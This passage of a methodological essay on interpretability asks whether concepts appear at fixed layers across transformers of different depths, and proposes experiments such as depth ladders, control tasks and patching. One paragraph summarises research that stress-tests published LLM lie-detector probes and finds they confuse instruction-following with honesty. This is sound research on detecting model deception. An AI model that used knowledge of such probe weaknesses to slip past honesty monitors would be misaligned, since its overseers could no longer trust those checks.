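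The bias can be much smaller in language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports a bias of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. But when the curve is as flat as it was for "unknown", a bias of 0.01 is enough to move the peak across most of the network.

The defender's reply about noise is weaker than it seems, because researchers often use the same test texts for every model. Chance features of those texts can favour the same layers each time, so the errors are not independent and can align. Researchers can detect this by choosing the layer on one set of texts and confirming it on another, ideally from a different source.

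In the EEG study, the largest advantage for an intermediate layer that survived validation was 0.202, but an untrained copy of the same network, with random weights, showed much the same curve. The architecture alone had produced the curve, so it can't be evidence of anything the model learned.

### Surface cues in the example texts

The earliest peaks for evaluation awareness may have come from differences in wording, and the same can happen with any concept whose example texts contain words that give it away. Every transformer receives those words at its first layer, so the concept would seem to appear early, at nearly the same layer number in every model regardless of depth. Comparing models of different depths therefore can't rule out this explanation.

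In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, for example, the best layer for detecting social bias on a more varied set of texts was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and bias type. The paper attributes this to the particular words that mark the bias. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probes back to the features that drive them. For toxicity, the most important feature was in layer 0. For sentiment, the most informative feature responded almost identically to positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a review.

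Such cues can also affect the layer where "honesty" appears. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt several published lie detectors for Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They chose each probe's layer using validation examples from its own training data. For two of the probes, this method would have selected layers 4 and 5. When they used a set of role-play scenarios to choose the layers instead, they got layers 22 and 36, with the same model and the same training data for each probe.

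One of these two probes was trained on factual statements preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The instruction alone reveals the label, and an early layer can detect that. von Klinski and colleagues also tested whether lie detectors confuse telling the truth with following instructions. In one example, the model has to write the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Nearly all of the earlier probes scored the false answers as more truthful. Their "honesty" layer may therefore be one where probes can easily detect whether the model is following instructions.

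Steering vectors can contain similar shortcuts. Kocielnik and colleagues built some steering vectors from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", then removed directions that represented surface features such as large quantities. After that, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on risk-taking.

The standard check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of difficulty, from recalling facts to creating something new. A probe reached about 90% accuracy, while a classifier based on word frequencies reached 73% and guessing would get 17%. The gap between 73% and 90% is evidence that the model adds something beyond word frequencies. But if the onset threshold is below 73%, the onset could be the layer where the probe can read the words. The first layer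 where the probe beats the text-only classifier is a more informative onset.

Examples with misleading wording are a harder test for a probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B for the capabilities a request calls for. On 220 deceptively worded requests, the probe got 60% fully right and a word-count classifier got 39%, so the probe had learned more than word counts. But it had scored 94% on ordinary requests, so it may have relied partly on the wording.

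### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may also learn the task from its training examples, as Billa's weekday probe could have done. If "walk" is usually a verb in the examples, a probe for parts of speech only needs to recognise the word, which is easy at the first layer of any model. This would also put the onset at the same early layer number in models of every depth.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes one for parts of speech. The researchers assign every distinct word a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can get them right only by memorising words. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the useful quantity is then

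selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Here is an invented example:

| Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

With an accuracy threshold of 0.75, the onset is at layer 1, but the probe does almost as well there on meaningless labels. If we instead require a selectivity of at least 0.15, the onset among these layers is layer 6.

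A control task has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was a token's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control shuffled the labels among tokens at the same position. A selectivity threshold could miss a concept that depends on the whole sentence. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two such grammatical properties throughout training, because the control labels, which depend only on the word, were easier to read. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks aren't needed in its setting, partly because its simple linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

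The defender can sometimes rule this explanation out. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on shuffled labels for three formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. The control probes did no better than guessing at any layer, while most of the real probes were almost perfect. If control accuracy stays flat across layers and real accuracy rises at a particular layer, the probe's own learning can't explain the rise.

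### Models that are not independent

Ten models that agree are not necessarily ten pieces of evidence. Models from one family often share training data, design and training methods. If the results of n models have an average correlation of r with each other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. With six models and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. The correlation is hard to estimate in practice, but a cautious study can count families instead of models. Of Raj's three 32-layer models, for example, two came from Meta.

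Links between families are harder to see. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text and copy each other's published methods. Some use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a base model still work in models distilled from it, and uses a single layer number for each family. If a distilled model starts from the base model's weights, finding a concept at the same layer in both is weak evidence about transformers in general.

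If developers trained a 32-layer and an 80-layer model from scratch, the defender can reasonably argue that shared data might explain why both learn the same concept, but not why it appears at layer 12 in both. This argument fails if a developer built the 80-layer model by adding new layers on top of the trained 32-layer one, because the first 32 layers began with the same weights and might have kept their concepts.

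Models from the same family don't provide a clean test of depth either. Wu and colleagues note that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, which may differ in data and methods as well as size. Differences between models in a family may therefore not be due to depth alone. The models can also be too similar to count as independent cases.

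## What would count as an architectural universal?

Suppose researchers find sarcasm at layer 12 in ten transformers of very different depths, and none of the measurement problems explains it. The models could still have only the layer number in common, because each could compute sarcasm in a different way.

### Five things that models can share

Two models can agree in at least five respects:

- content: both represent the concept
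- geometry: both arrange their concepts in the same way, for example with "happy" closer to "cheerful" than to "angry"
- order: concepts appear in the same sequence over depth
- location: a concept appears at the same layer index, or at the same relative depth
- mechanism: both compute the concept by the same steps

Models can agree on content, geometry, order and location and still differ in mechanism. The clearest example comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. With 12 hours, 9 + 5 gives 2. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe two circuits that earlier researchers had found in transformers with a single layer. Both circuits place each number a on a circle of p numbers, at the point

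E(a) = [cos(2πa/p), sin(2πa/p)]

In the "clock" circuit, attention adds the two angles, which gives the point for a + b. In the "pizza" circuit, attention only takes the midpoint of E(a) and E(b).

With p = 12, the clock circuit turns 3 + 5 into the point for 8, at 240°. The pizza circuit produces the midpoint between the points for 3 and 5, at 120°. For 0 + 8, which has the same answer, the midpoint is on the opposite side, at 300°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 8 lie on one line through the centre, and the MLP has to compute the answer from that line. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, and this circle can't determine the answer. Networks usually learn several circles with different spacings.

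The clock and pizza circuits represent the same numbers on the same circle, and both have computed the sum by the end of layer 1, but they use different mechanisms. In a one-layer network, the order and location could hardly have differed, so this isn't evidence about large models. Within that layer, the locations do differ, because the clock circuit has the sum after attention and the pizza circuit has it only after the MLP.

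### The universality hypothesis

The claim that different networks learn the same things is older than most work on language models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists it as one of three speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

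Their evidence came from image networks. They had found curve detectors in four architectures, along with detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal". Stronger evidence would require researchers to show that the same feature forms in many models, and not just a correlated one, since a fur detector could easily be mistaken for a dog detector. Researchers would then have to find matching features over several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

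The hypothesis is therefore about content and mechanism. It also implies some shared order, because a circuit builds features out of earlier ones. In one of the networks, a car detector responds to windows above wheels, so the detectors for windows and wheels have to come first. But the hypothesis doesn't imply a fixed layer, and it would still hold if the car detector were at layer 6 in one model and layer 15 in another.

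Later authors distinguish strong and weak versions of universality, but they don't always define them the same way. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses strong universality to mean that all models necessarily converge on the same basic building blocks, and weak universality to mean that models find similar solutions when their task, data and architecture are similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses weak universality to mean that models run the same algorithms but encode them differently. A result that supports "weak universality" could therefore concern features in one paper and mechanisms in another.

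Whether features match also depends on what counts as a match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that when the same small transformer is trained from different random starting points, the feature directions differ until one model's space is rotated to fit the other's. If that holds generally, comparisons of activations should show much more agreement than the comparisons of weights that Olah and colleagues wanted to make. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that only 5% of features were transferable between different architectures, and that features which looked alike often encoded different information.

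### Different circuits, one algorithm

Networks trained on the same modular addition data can learn either the clock or the pizza circuit, depending on their training settings, and some networks contain both. This once looked like a counterexample to universality, but McCracken and colleagues argue that the two circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

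The exact theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. The first condition allows 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, the second allows 3, 8 and 13, and only 8 satisfies both.

This doesn't work directly for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors except 1. The networks do something similar with looser sets. One neuron might respond when the answer is 10, 21, 32 or 43, which are 11 apart, while other neurons use other step sizes. Each neuron supports many candidates, but the correct answer gets the most support overall.

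McCracken and colleagues also calculate how many step sizes, or frequencies, a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random from those available for n numbers, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for 59 numbers and six are enough for 590. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n in trained networks with the clock circuit, the pizza circuit or no attention.

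*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar result using a different method. It finds that all the architectures it studied arrange their activations in the same class of geometric shapes, and concludes that the clock and pizza networks are no longer a counterexample.

Whether the mechanisms are the same depends on how we describe them, because the networks differ in what attention computes but narrow down the candidates in the same way. A more abstract description is also easier for different networks to share. McCracken and colleagues' definition allows a neuron's set to contain anything from three numbers to all of them, so finding neurons that respond to such sets in every network means little by itself. The logarithmic growth is better evidence because it didn't have to appear, and it doesn't appear in the simplest networks, which have one hidden layer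 and no trained embedding. These learn about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so sharply.

To test the fixed-complexity hypothesis, it is useful to describe circuits at a level that counts sequential steps. Two models' circuits can follow the same abstract algorithm but need different numbers of layers, so a shared algorithm gives us no reason to expect a concept to appear at the same layer in both models.

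### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious claim about geometry. It proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, and even on images instead of text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and the models recover the real things that cast them.

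They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. For one kind of training, in which a model learns to tell things that occur together from random pairs, they also derive where convergence should end:

f(x) · f(y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] + c

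Here f(x) is the vector for x, P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur close together, and c is a constant. If two things occur close together eight times as often as they would by chance, the product of their vectors is log 8 + c. In an idealised world where images and text carry exactly the same information, both would give the same products.

This derivation describes the geometry of a finished representation, which a model could reach at any layer. The experiments don't test which layer that is. To compare a language model with a vision model, Huh and colleagues scored every pair of layers by shared nearest neighbours and kept the highest score, so a match between layer 5 of one model and layer 30 of the other would count as much as a match at layer 12 in both.

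Language models that predicted text better resembled vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

Part of the trend they and others reported came from the measurements. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of language and vision models. They shuffled which image belonged to which caption, recalculated the highest score over all layers, and used the 95th percentile τ of the shuffled results as a new zero point:

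calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

With τ = 0.25, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.07, and anything below τ becomes 0. Linear CKA, which measures similarity over all the examples, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before this correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which examples are neighbours. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic version, since models that shared their whole geometry would also share their neighbours.

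A philosophical objection applies to both versions. If dogs and fur nearly always occur together in the data, a similarity score can't show whether a vector represents dogs, fur, or the presence of either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis therefore risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared representation. Olah and colleagues asked for evidence from weights because of the same worry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

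### The same code concepts at different layers

Few studies measure content, location and mechanism separately. *What, Where, and How* (Piotr Wilam, July 2026) does so in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, which has 32. It measures 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports, in the same way in both models.

For each concept, Wilam wrote prompts that use it properly, such as a real `for` loop, and others in which the keyword appears only in a comment, a string or a name. A neuron belongs to the concept if it is active in all the proper prompts, and is specific to it if it isn't also active for the bare keyword. The main measure is the share of the concept's neurons that are specific. If 200 neurons respond to `for` loops and 150 of them also respond to the word "for" in a comment, the share is 0.25.

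The models largely agreed on which concepts have specific neurons. The rank correlation between them was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. They disagreed on where the share was highest:

| Language | Qwen, 28 layers | DeepSeek, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Python | about layer 19 | layers 6–7 |
| Rust | about layer 17 | layers 6–7 |

The peak's location varied between models but was similar across languages, so it did not depend mainly on the language. The result fits neither a fixed layer index, which would put the Python peak in DeepSeek at layer 19, nor a fixed proportion of the model's depth, which would put it at about layer 22.

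The circuits also grew differently over depth. For six simple Python keywords, including `import` and `break`, Qwen's circuits spiked at layers 2 and 3. DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew smoothly.

Wilam concludes that universality is a property of content and not of how the computation is organised. The evidence about content is fairly strong, but the evidence about location has some weaknesses. Wilam counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded 0.5 in absolute value and used this threshold for every layer of both models, but the same threshold can be strict in one model and loose in another. The six keywords also suggest that some of DeepSeek's early peaks are based on very few neurons.

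The peaks also aren't where the concepts first appear. In Qwen, linear probes could distinguish 24 of the Python concepts from their bare keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer, including the first. The probes may have used surface differences between the prompts, but these results are consistent with the concepts first appearing at the same early layer in both models.

Wilam cautions that the two models differ in training data, architecture, random initialization and the course of training, so comparing them can't show which of these moved the peak. The causal tests cover only Qwen on Python, where switching off the specific neurons had a clear effect for four of seven concepts, at layers 18 to 21.

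### A universal of the data

If every transformer trained on web text represents sarcasm, the reason may simply be that web text contains a lot of sarcasm. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that shared representations may come from shared structure in data. For example, word frequencies follow much the same law in many languages, and many kinds of images and sounds have similar statistics. The paper also describes image generators with quite different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

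The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the data, since its formula contains only the probabilities of things occurring together. Even the order in which concepts appear across layers could come from the data, if common patterns are easier to learn in early layers.

Despite the name, an architectural universal only has to survive a change of architecture. The architecture doesn't have to cause it. Changing one thing at a time helps to find the cause:

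| Cause of the shared property | New architecture, same data | Same architecture, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Structure in the data | Stays | Changes |
| The design of transformers | Changes | Stays |
| What the concept itself requires | Stays | Stays |

The fixed-complexity hypothesis belongs in the last row if a layer does a comparable amount of sequential work in each architecture. Agreement among transformers trained on similar web text is compatible with all three rows, because neither the architecture nor the data varies much. The available models are also not a random sample of possible designs. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit existing hardware, which would make models more alike than they need to be.

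Vision researchers have compared a wider range of designs. Mahner, Lam and colleagues studied 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). For each model, they broke down the similarities between 22,248 pictures of objects into 50 dimensions, such as one for animals or one for a colour. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 would mean a perfect match in every other model.

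Architecture, training objective, training data, model size and performance didn't explain which dimensions were universal. A dimension's meaning predicted its universality better. People could find no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped objects by kind. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these dimensions.

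This is good evidence that some content stays the same across architectures. The data could still be the cause, because the training sets differed but were largely pictures of the same world. The result also can't support a fixed layer number, since the main analysis used the second-to-last layer of every model. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, and their content became more semantic with depth.

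### The standard for a layer number

To show that a layer number is an architectural universal, researchers would have to change the architecture while holding the data, the tokenizer and the training objective fixed. Any of those three could change the layer where a concept first appears. If a tokenizer splits "sarcastically" into four pieces, the model has to combine them, so concepts that depend on the word could appear later than they would if the word were kept whole. A model trained to process the whole sentence at once can use later words that aren't available to a next-word predictor. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba met much of this standard, but its result fits both a fixed layer number and a fixed proportion of depth, depending on what counts as a layer.

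A test for an architectural universal should vary depth, width and the way the model moves information between tokens. It also needs several training runs of each design, from different random starting points, because a difference between two designs could otherwise be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same design.

Finally, a universal rule must predict results in new models. The mixed formula, o = k + αL, has two adjustable numbers, so it fits the onsets in any two models of different depths perfectly. A rule gains support only if researchers specify it and the error they will accept in advance, then test it on models they didn't use to choose it. Wilam's study offers predictions of this kind, though not for a layer number. If its two models represent two general styles of processing, a third code model with an early peak should also build its circuits smoothly and share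 more neurons between Python and Rust.

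## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Existing models usually differ in width and training as well as depth. Training small models for the purpose would avoid this problem. The central experiment uses a depth ladder, a set of models that differ in number of layers and as little else as possible. Four other tests can use the same models or variations on them.

### A ladder of depths

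The ladder has models of 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers, with the same training text, tokenizer and objective. For each of about ten concepts, researchers fix the example texts, the probe and the onset rule before they see any results. They then measure the onset in every model and estimate the depth exponent b. If a concept's onset is layer 12 in the 32-layer model, the formulas predict these layers for the others:

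| Hypothesis | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers | 64 layers | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed index | absent | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Fixed proportion | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 1 |
| Mixed, o = 6 + 0.1875L | 7.5 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Fixed distance from the output | absent | absent | 12 | 44 | about 1.9 |

The shared-order hypothesis predicts only that the ten concepts come in the same order in every model.

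If a concept is absent from an 8-layer model, its onset should stay in the data as "later than layer 8". Leaving such models out would raise b, because shallow models would then contribute only early onsets.

Adding layers also adds parameters, and larger models usually perform better. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, faced the same problem when they tested whether deeper models are better at combining familiar words and structures in new ways. They made each layer's MLP narrower as they added layers. Without the embeddings, a model has about

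N = L(2df + 4d²)

parameters, where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and f the width of the MLP's hidden layer. Petty and colleagues kept d and the attention heads the same and changed f to keep N constant. They did this for three sizes, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters.

The ladder should run both ways, once with a fixed MLP width and once with a fixed parameter count. With d = 512, the designs would be:

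| Layers | f, fixed width | Parameters | f, fixed parameter count | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 25 million | 11,264 | 101 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 50 million | 5,120 | 101 million |
| 32 | 2,048 | 101 million | 2,048 | 101 million |
| 64 | 2,048 | 201 million | 512 | 101 million |

The 32-layer model belongs to both ladders, so there are seven designs to train. The second ladder can't include much deeper models, because Petty and colleagues found that predictions got worse once f was smaller than d.

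If a concept stays at layer 12 in both ladders, neither parameter count nor MLP width can explain its position. If it stays there only when the width is fixed, and appears later when deeper models have narrower MLPs, a weaker form of the hypothesis might still hold, in which the minimum number of layers a concept needs depends on how much each layer can compute.

Another option is to narrow the whole model. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) did this for models with 20 million parameters, going from 8 layers of width 448 to 48 layers of width 192. The test loss barely changed, from 1.088 to 1.078, so depth can vary sixfold with little effect on how well a model predicts text. But a narrower stream has less room for concepts, so Petty and colleagues' method suits this question better.

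Even with equal parameter counts, some models will predict text better than others, and a better model might form a concept in an earlier layer for that reason alone. To control for this, Petty and colleagues also compared checkpoints (copies saved during training) at which the models predicted text equally well. The ladder needs the same check because a concept's location can change during training. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) measured the causal effect of concepts in seven models. For two of its three ways of selecting concepts, the centre of this effect moved towards later layers in at least six of the models.

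The learning rate also has to suit each depth. If every model used the same rate, some depths would train worse than others, and the exponent could partly reflect that difference. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) divided a base rate of 5 by the product of the width and the square root of the depth, after testing the rule on very wide and very deep models. At a width of 512, this gives a rate of about 0.0035 for 8 layers and 0.0012 for 64.

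### How many models are needed

Suppose we know that a concept's onset is layer 12 in 32-layer models, and want to use models of another depth to decide between a fixed index and a fixed proportion. The number of models needed is roughly

n = (2.8σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the onset between models of the same depth, and δ is the distance between the two predictions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

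| Depth of the new models | Fixed index | Fixed proportion | δ | n if σ = 2 | n if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 28 | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 14 | 56 |
| 64 | 12 | 24 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

A single 64-layer model can therefore replace fourteen 28-layer models in this test. The calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed, that σ is known, that one of the two hypotheses is true and that the models are independent. It also treats layer 12, the onset in the 32-layer models, as exact. If researchers have to estimate that onset too, they need about twice as many 28-layer models (28) and an equal number of 32-layer models. Comparing 32 layers with 64 still takes only one model of each depth.

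Independence is the hardest assumption to meet with existing models. If their onsets have a correlation of only 0.2, fourteen models provide about as much evidence as four independent ones, and adding more could never provide more evidence than five. More 28-layer models would then never settle the question. In the ladder, the shared training data affects every depth, so its influence should largely cancel out when we compare depths.

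One model per depth would still be a poor design, because the value of σ is a guess and some training runs go wrong. If σ = 2 and the onset is at layer 12 at every depth, five runs each at 16, 32 and 64 layers would give b a standard error of about 0.08, small enough to tell 0 from 0.5 or 1. The five runs at each depth need different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights and the order of the data. Using the same five seeds at every depth would also allow comparisons between models that read the data in the same order.

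Five runs of each of seven designs make 35 models, but researchers may have to start more than 35 runs because some may fail. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model from nine seeds, and only five runs converged. At that rate, 35 usable models would take 63 attempts. But the failure rate depends heavily on the training method, and Oskin deliberately did not repair failed runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found only two outliers by accuracy among fifty runs, both in their largest models. Researchers should not use a run's onset layers to decide whether to exclude it, because they could discard inconvenient results without meaning to.

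### Concepts with a known number of steps

A synthetic task can set the number of steps a model needs, which nobody knows in advance for sentiment or sarcasm. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and trained small GPT-2-style models to answer questions that chain two, three or four of them. To find the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, the model first has to find Robert, so the people along the chain are concepts with a known order.

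Yao and colleagues used probes to find these people in a four-step model. Earlier people appeared in shallower layers and later ones in deeper layers. They also prove a lower bound suggesting that the number of layers has to grow with the number of steps. This supports the first part of the fixed-complexity argument, but it doesn't show whether Robert would appear at the same layer number in a deeper model.

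To test that, researchers can train the ladder on the same facts and questions and record the layer where each person first appears. Suppose three successive people appear at layers 3, 5 and 7 of a 16-layer model. In a 32-layer model, they should appear at 3, 5 and 7 if the layer index is fixed, and at 6, 10 and 14 if the proportion of depth is fixed. The spacing between steps is useful because a fixed number of layers for reading the question would shift all three people equally and leave the spacing unchanged.

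In a stricter test, researchers first train models with one layer, two layers and so on until one solves the task. If that model has six layers, the fixed-complexity hypothesis predicts that the answer will first appear at layer 6 of a 64-layer model. Researchers have this number before they test the deep model, so they can't adjust it to fit the result.

However, a shallow model may fail because it has seen too few examples. Yao and colleagues found that 20,000 training questions were enough for two steps in their larger dataset, but three steps took ten times as many and four took a hundred times as many. Most of this growth came from the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four steps. That restriction would reduce the data the experiment needs, but the model might then learn the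 first two steps as a single fact. Teaching shorter chains first also reduced the number of questions needed, and is a better option for this experiment.

The number of layers a transformer needs can also grow more slowly than the number of steps. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), each extra layer roughly doubled the length of the chain of references that small trained models could follow. This is a good reason to measure the minimum number of layers with shallow models rather than assume it equals the number of steps.

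Intermediate steps may also be hard to find. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied models that do part of their reasoning in hidden vectors before answering. On arithmetic chains of four or more steps, the logit lens reliably showed only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two. A missing step could mean that the model took a shortcut or that the logit lens failed to detect it. Researchers should use patching to confirm that a step exists before comparing its location across models of different depths.

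For natural language, Petty and colleagues come closest to measuring a minimum depth. They fine-tuned their models on COGS, a task that turns sentences into logical formulas. Accuracy levelled off at 4 to 6 layers in all three size classes, as we would expect if the task needed a certain number of layers whatever the model's size. But in a version with simpler formulas for the same kinds of sentences, accuracy levelled off at 2 to 4 layers, so the minimum depends partly on the format of the answer. Even the deepest models mostly failed on new sentence structures, so the 4-to-6-layer figure applies mainly to using familiar words in new positions.

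### Probing and patching the same models

Each concept also needs a causal onset, which patching can provide. When Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a family story, they measured how far a copied vector restored the original answer. Let D be the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. After copying one vector from the original run into the changed run, the recovery is

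R = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

with negative values counted as 0. If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 1 after patching, R is 0.5, so the copied vector restored half of the difference.

Patching the changed word works in early layers, before its information has moved to other tokens. Patching the final token works only once the information has arrived there, so the first layer where R reaches 0.5 at that token can serve as the causal onset. Testing every token at every layer takes a lot of compute, and Curth and colleagues limited themselves to about 30 examples per setting. Patching only the final token would take 1,920 patched runs for 30 examples in a 64-layer model.

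The fixed-complexity hypothesis predicts an exponent near 0 for the onset measured by probes. If the model uses the concept as soon as it is available, the causal onset should also stay at the same layer. But the two onsets could well differ. For example, the probe onset might stay at layer 12 while the causal onset moved from layer 16 of 32 to layer 32 of 64. The concept would then appear at a fixed layer, but the model would start using it halfway through its depth. A probe that detected a surface cue at layer 12 would give the same result, so the text-only controls matter most in this case.

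Finding a causal onset requires a model in which the causal effect varies with depth, because the onset on a nearly flat curve depends mostly on the threshold. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, the effect hardly varied with depth in Pythia models, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.14. In OLMo models, the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.63.

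Researchers also have to choose a measure that doesn't change with width. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66%, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. Removing a random direction has less effect in a wider model, so the ratio of the two effects grows with width even if the concept's own effect stays the same. If that ratio is used to define the layer where a concept appears, the layer could differ between narrow and wide models for this reason alone.

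For the probes, a good safeguard is to train on one kind of text and test on another, such as film reviews and restaurant reviews. *How are linear representations learned?* derives an approximate error rate for such a test:

error ≈ Φ(−sα)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the cosine between the concept's directions in the two kinds of text, and s measures how well separated the classes are in the second kind. With s = 2, the error is about 4% if α is 0.9 and 27% if α is 0.3. In the same theory, α increases with a network's total depth, at least in simple linear networks. A deeper model could then pass the threshold at an earlier layer because its directions agree better, so studies should report α alongside the onset.

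### Changing what a layer can do

An exponent near 0 wouldn't show whether concepts appear after 12 layers, 24 sublayers or 24 sequential steps, because these are all the same point in a standard transformer. Models with other designs can separate the three counts. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so each layer has two sublayers but takes one step. Mamba has a single state-space block per layer, so each layer has one sublayer and takes one step.

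If all three designs have 64 layers and the same width, data and tokenizer, a concept at layer 12 of the standard model should appear here:

| What the number counts | Standard | Parallel | State-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Sublayers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Sequential steps | 12 | 24 | 24 |

This test is worth running only if the ladder favours a fixed index. Under a fixed proportion, the concept would be at layer 12 in all three designs, because they have the same number of layers. The state-space result will also be harder to interpret, because an onset at layer 17, for example, might only mean that a Mamba block does a different amount of computation from a transformer sublayer.

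Another version of the ladder could use models that run the same block repeatedly. Petty and colleagues suggest sharing weights between layers as an alternative way to control for size. Running one block 16, 32 or 64 times keeps both the width and the number of parameters fixed as depth changes, which neither of the main ladders does. But each pass has to use the same weights, so a concept's location in these models may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

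To choose the number of passes, *The Neural Data Router* (2021) multiplies the length of the longest chain of operations by the number of steps per operation, then adds a few. In ListOps, a task with nested operations on lists of numbers, each operation took two steps, so four nested operations need eight passes and a few more. Because every pass uses the same weights, researchers can also run more passes after training than during it.

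To test the hypothesis, researchers have to train a separate model for each number of passes. Running one trained model for 64 passes instead of 32 would not test it, because unless the model receives information about the total, its first 32 passes are the same calculation whether or not 32 more follow. The onset therefore could not move.

### Moving concept directions between models

The last test asks whether matching layers represent a concept in the same way. Researchers take a concept direction from layer i of a 32-layer model and use it to classify texts at layer j of a 64-layer model. Three rules choose j:

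- matched index: j = i
- matched proportion: j = 2i
- a fitted mapping that can stretch some ranges of layers and compress others but never reverses their order

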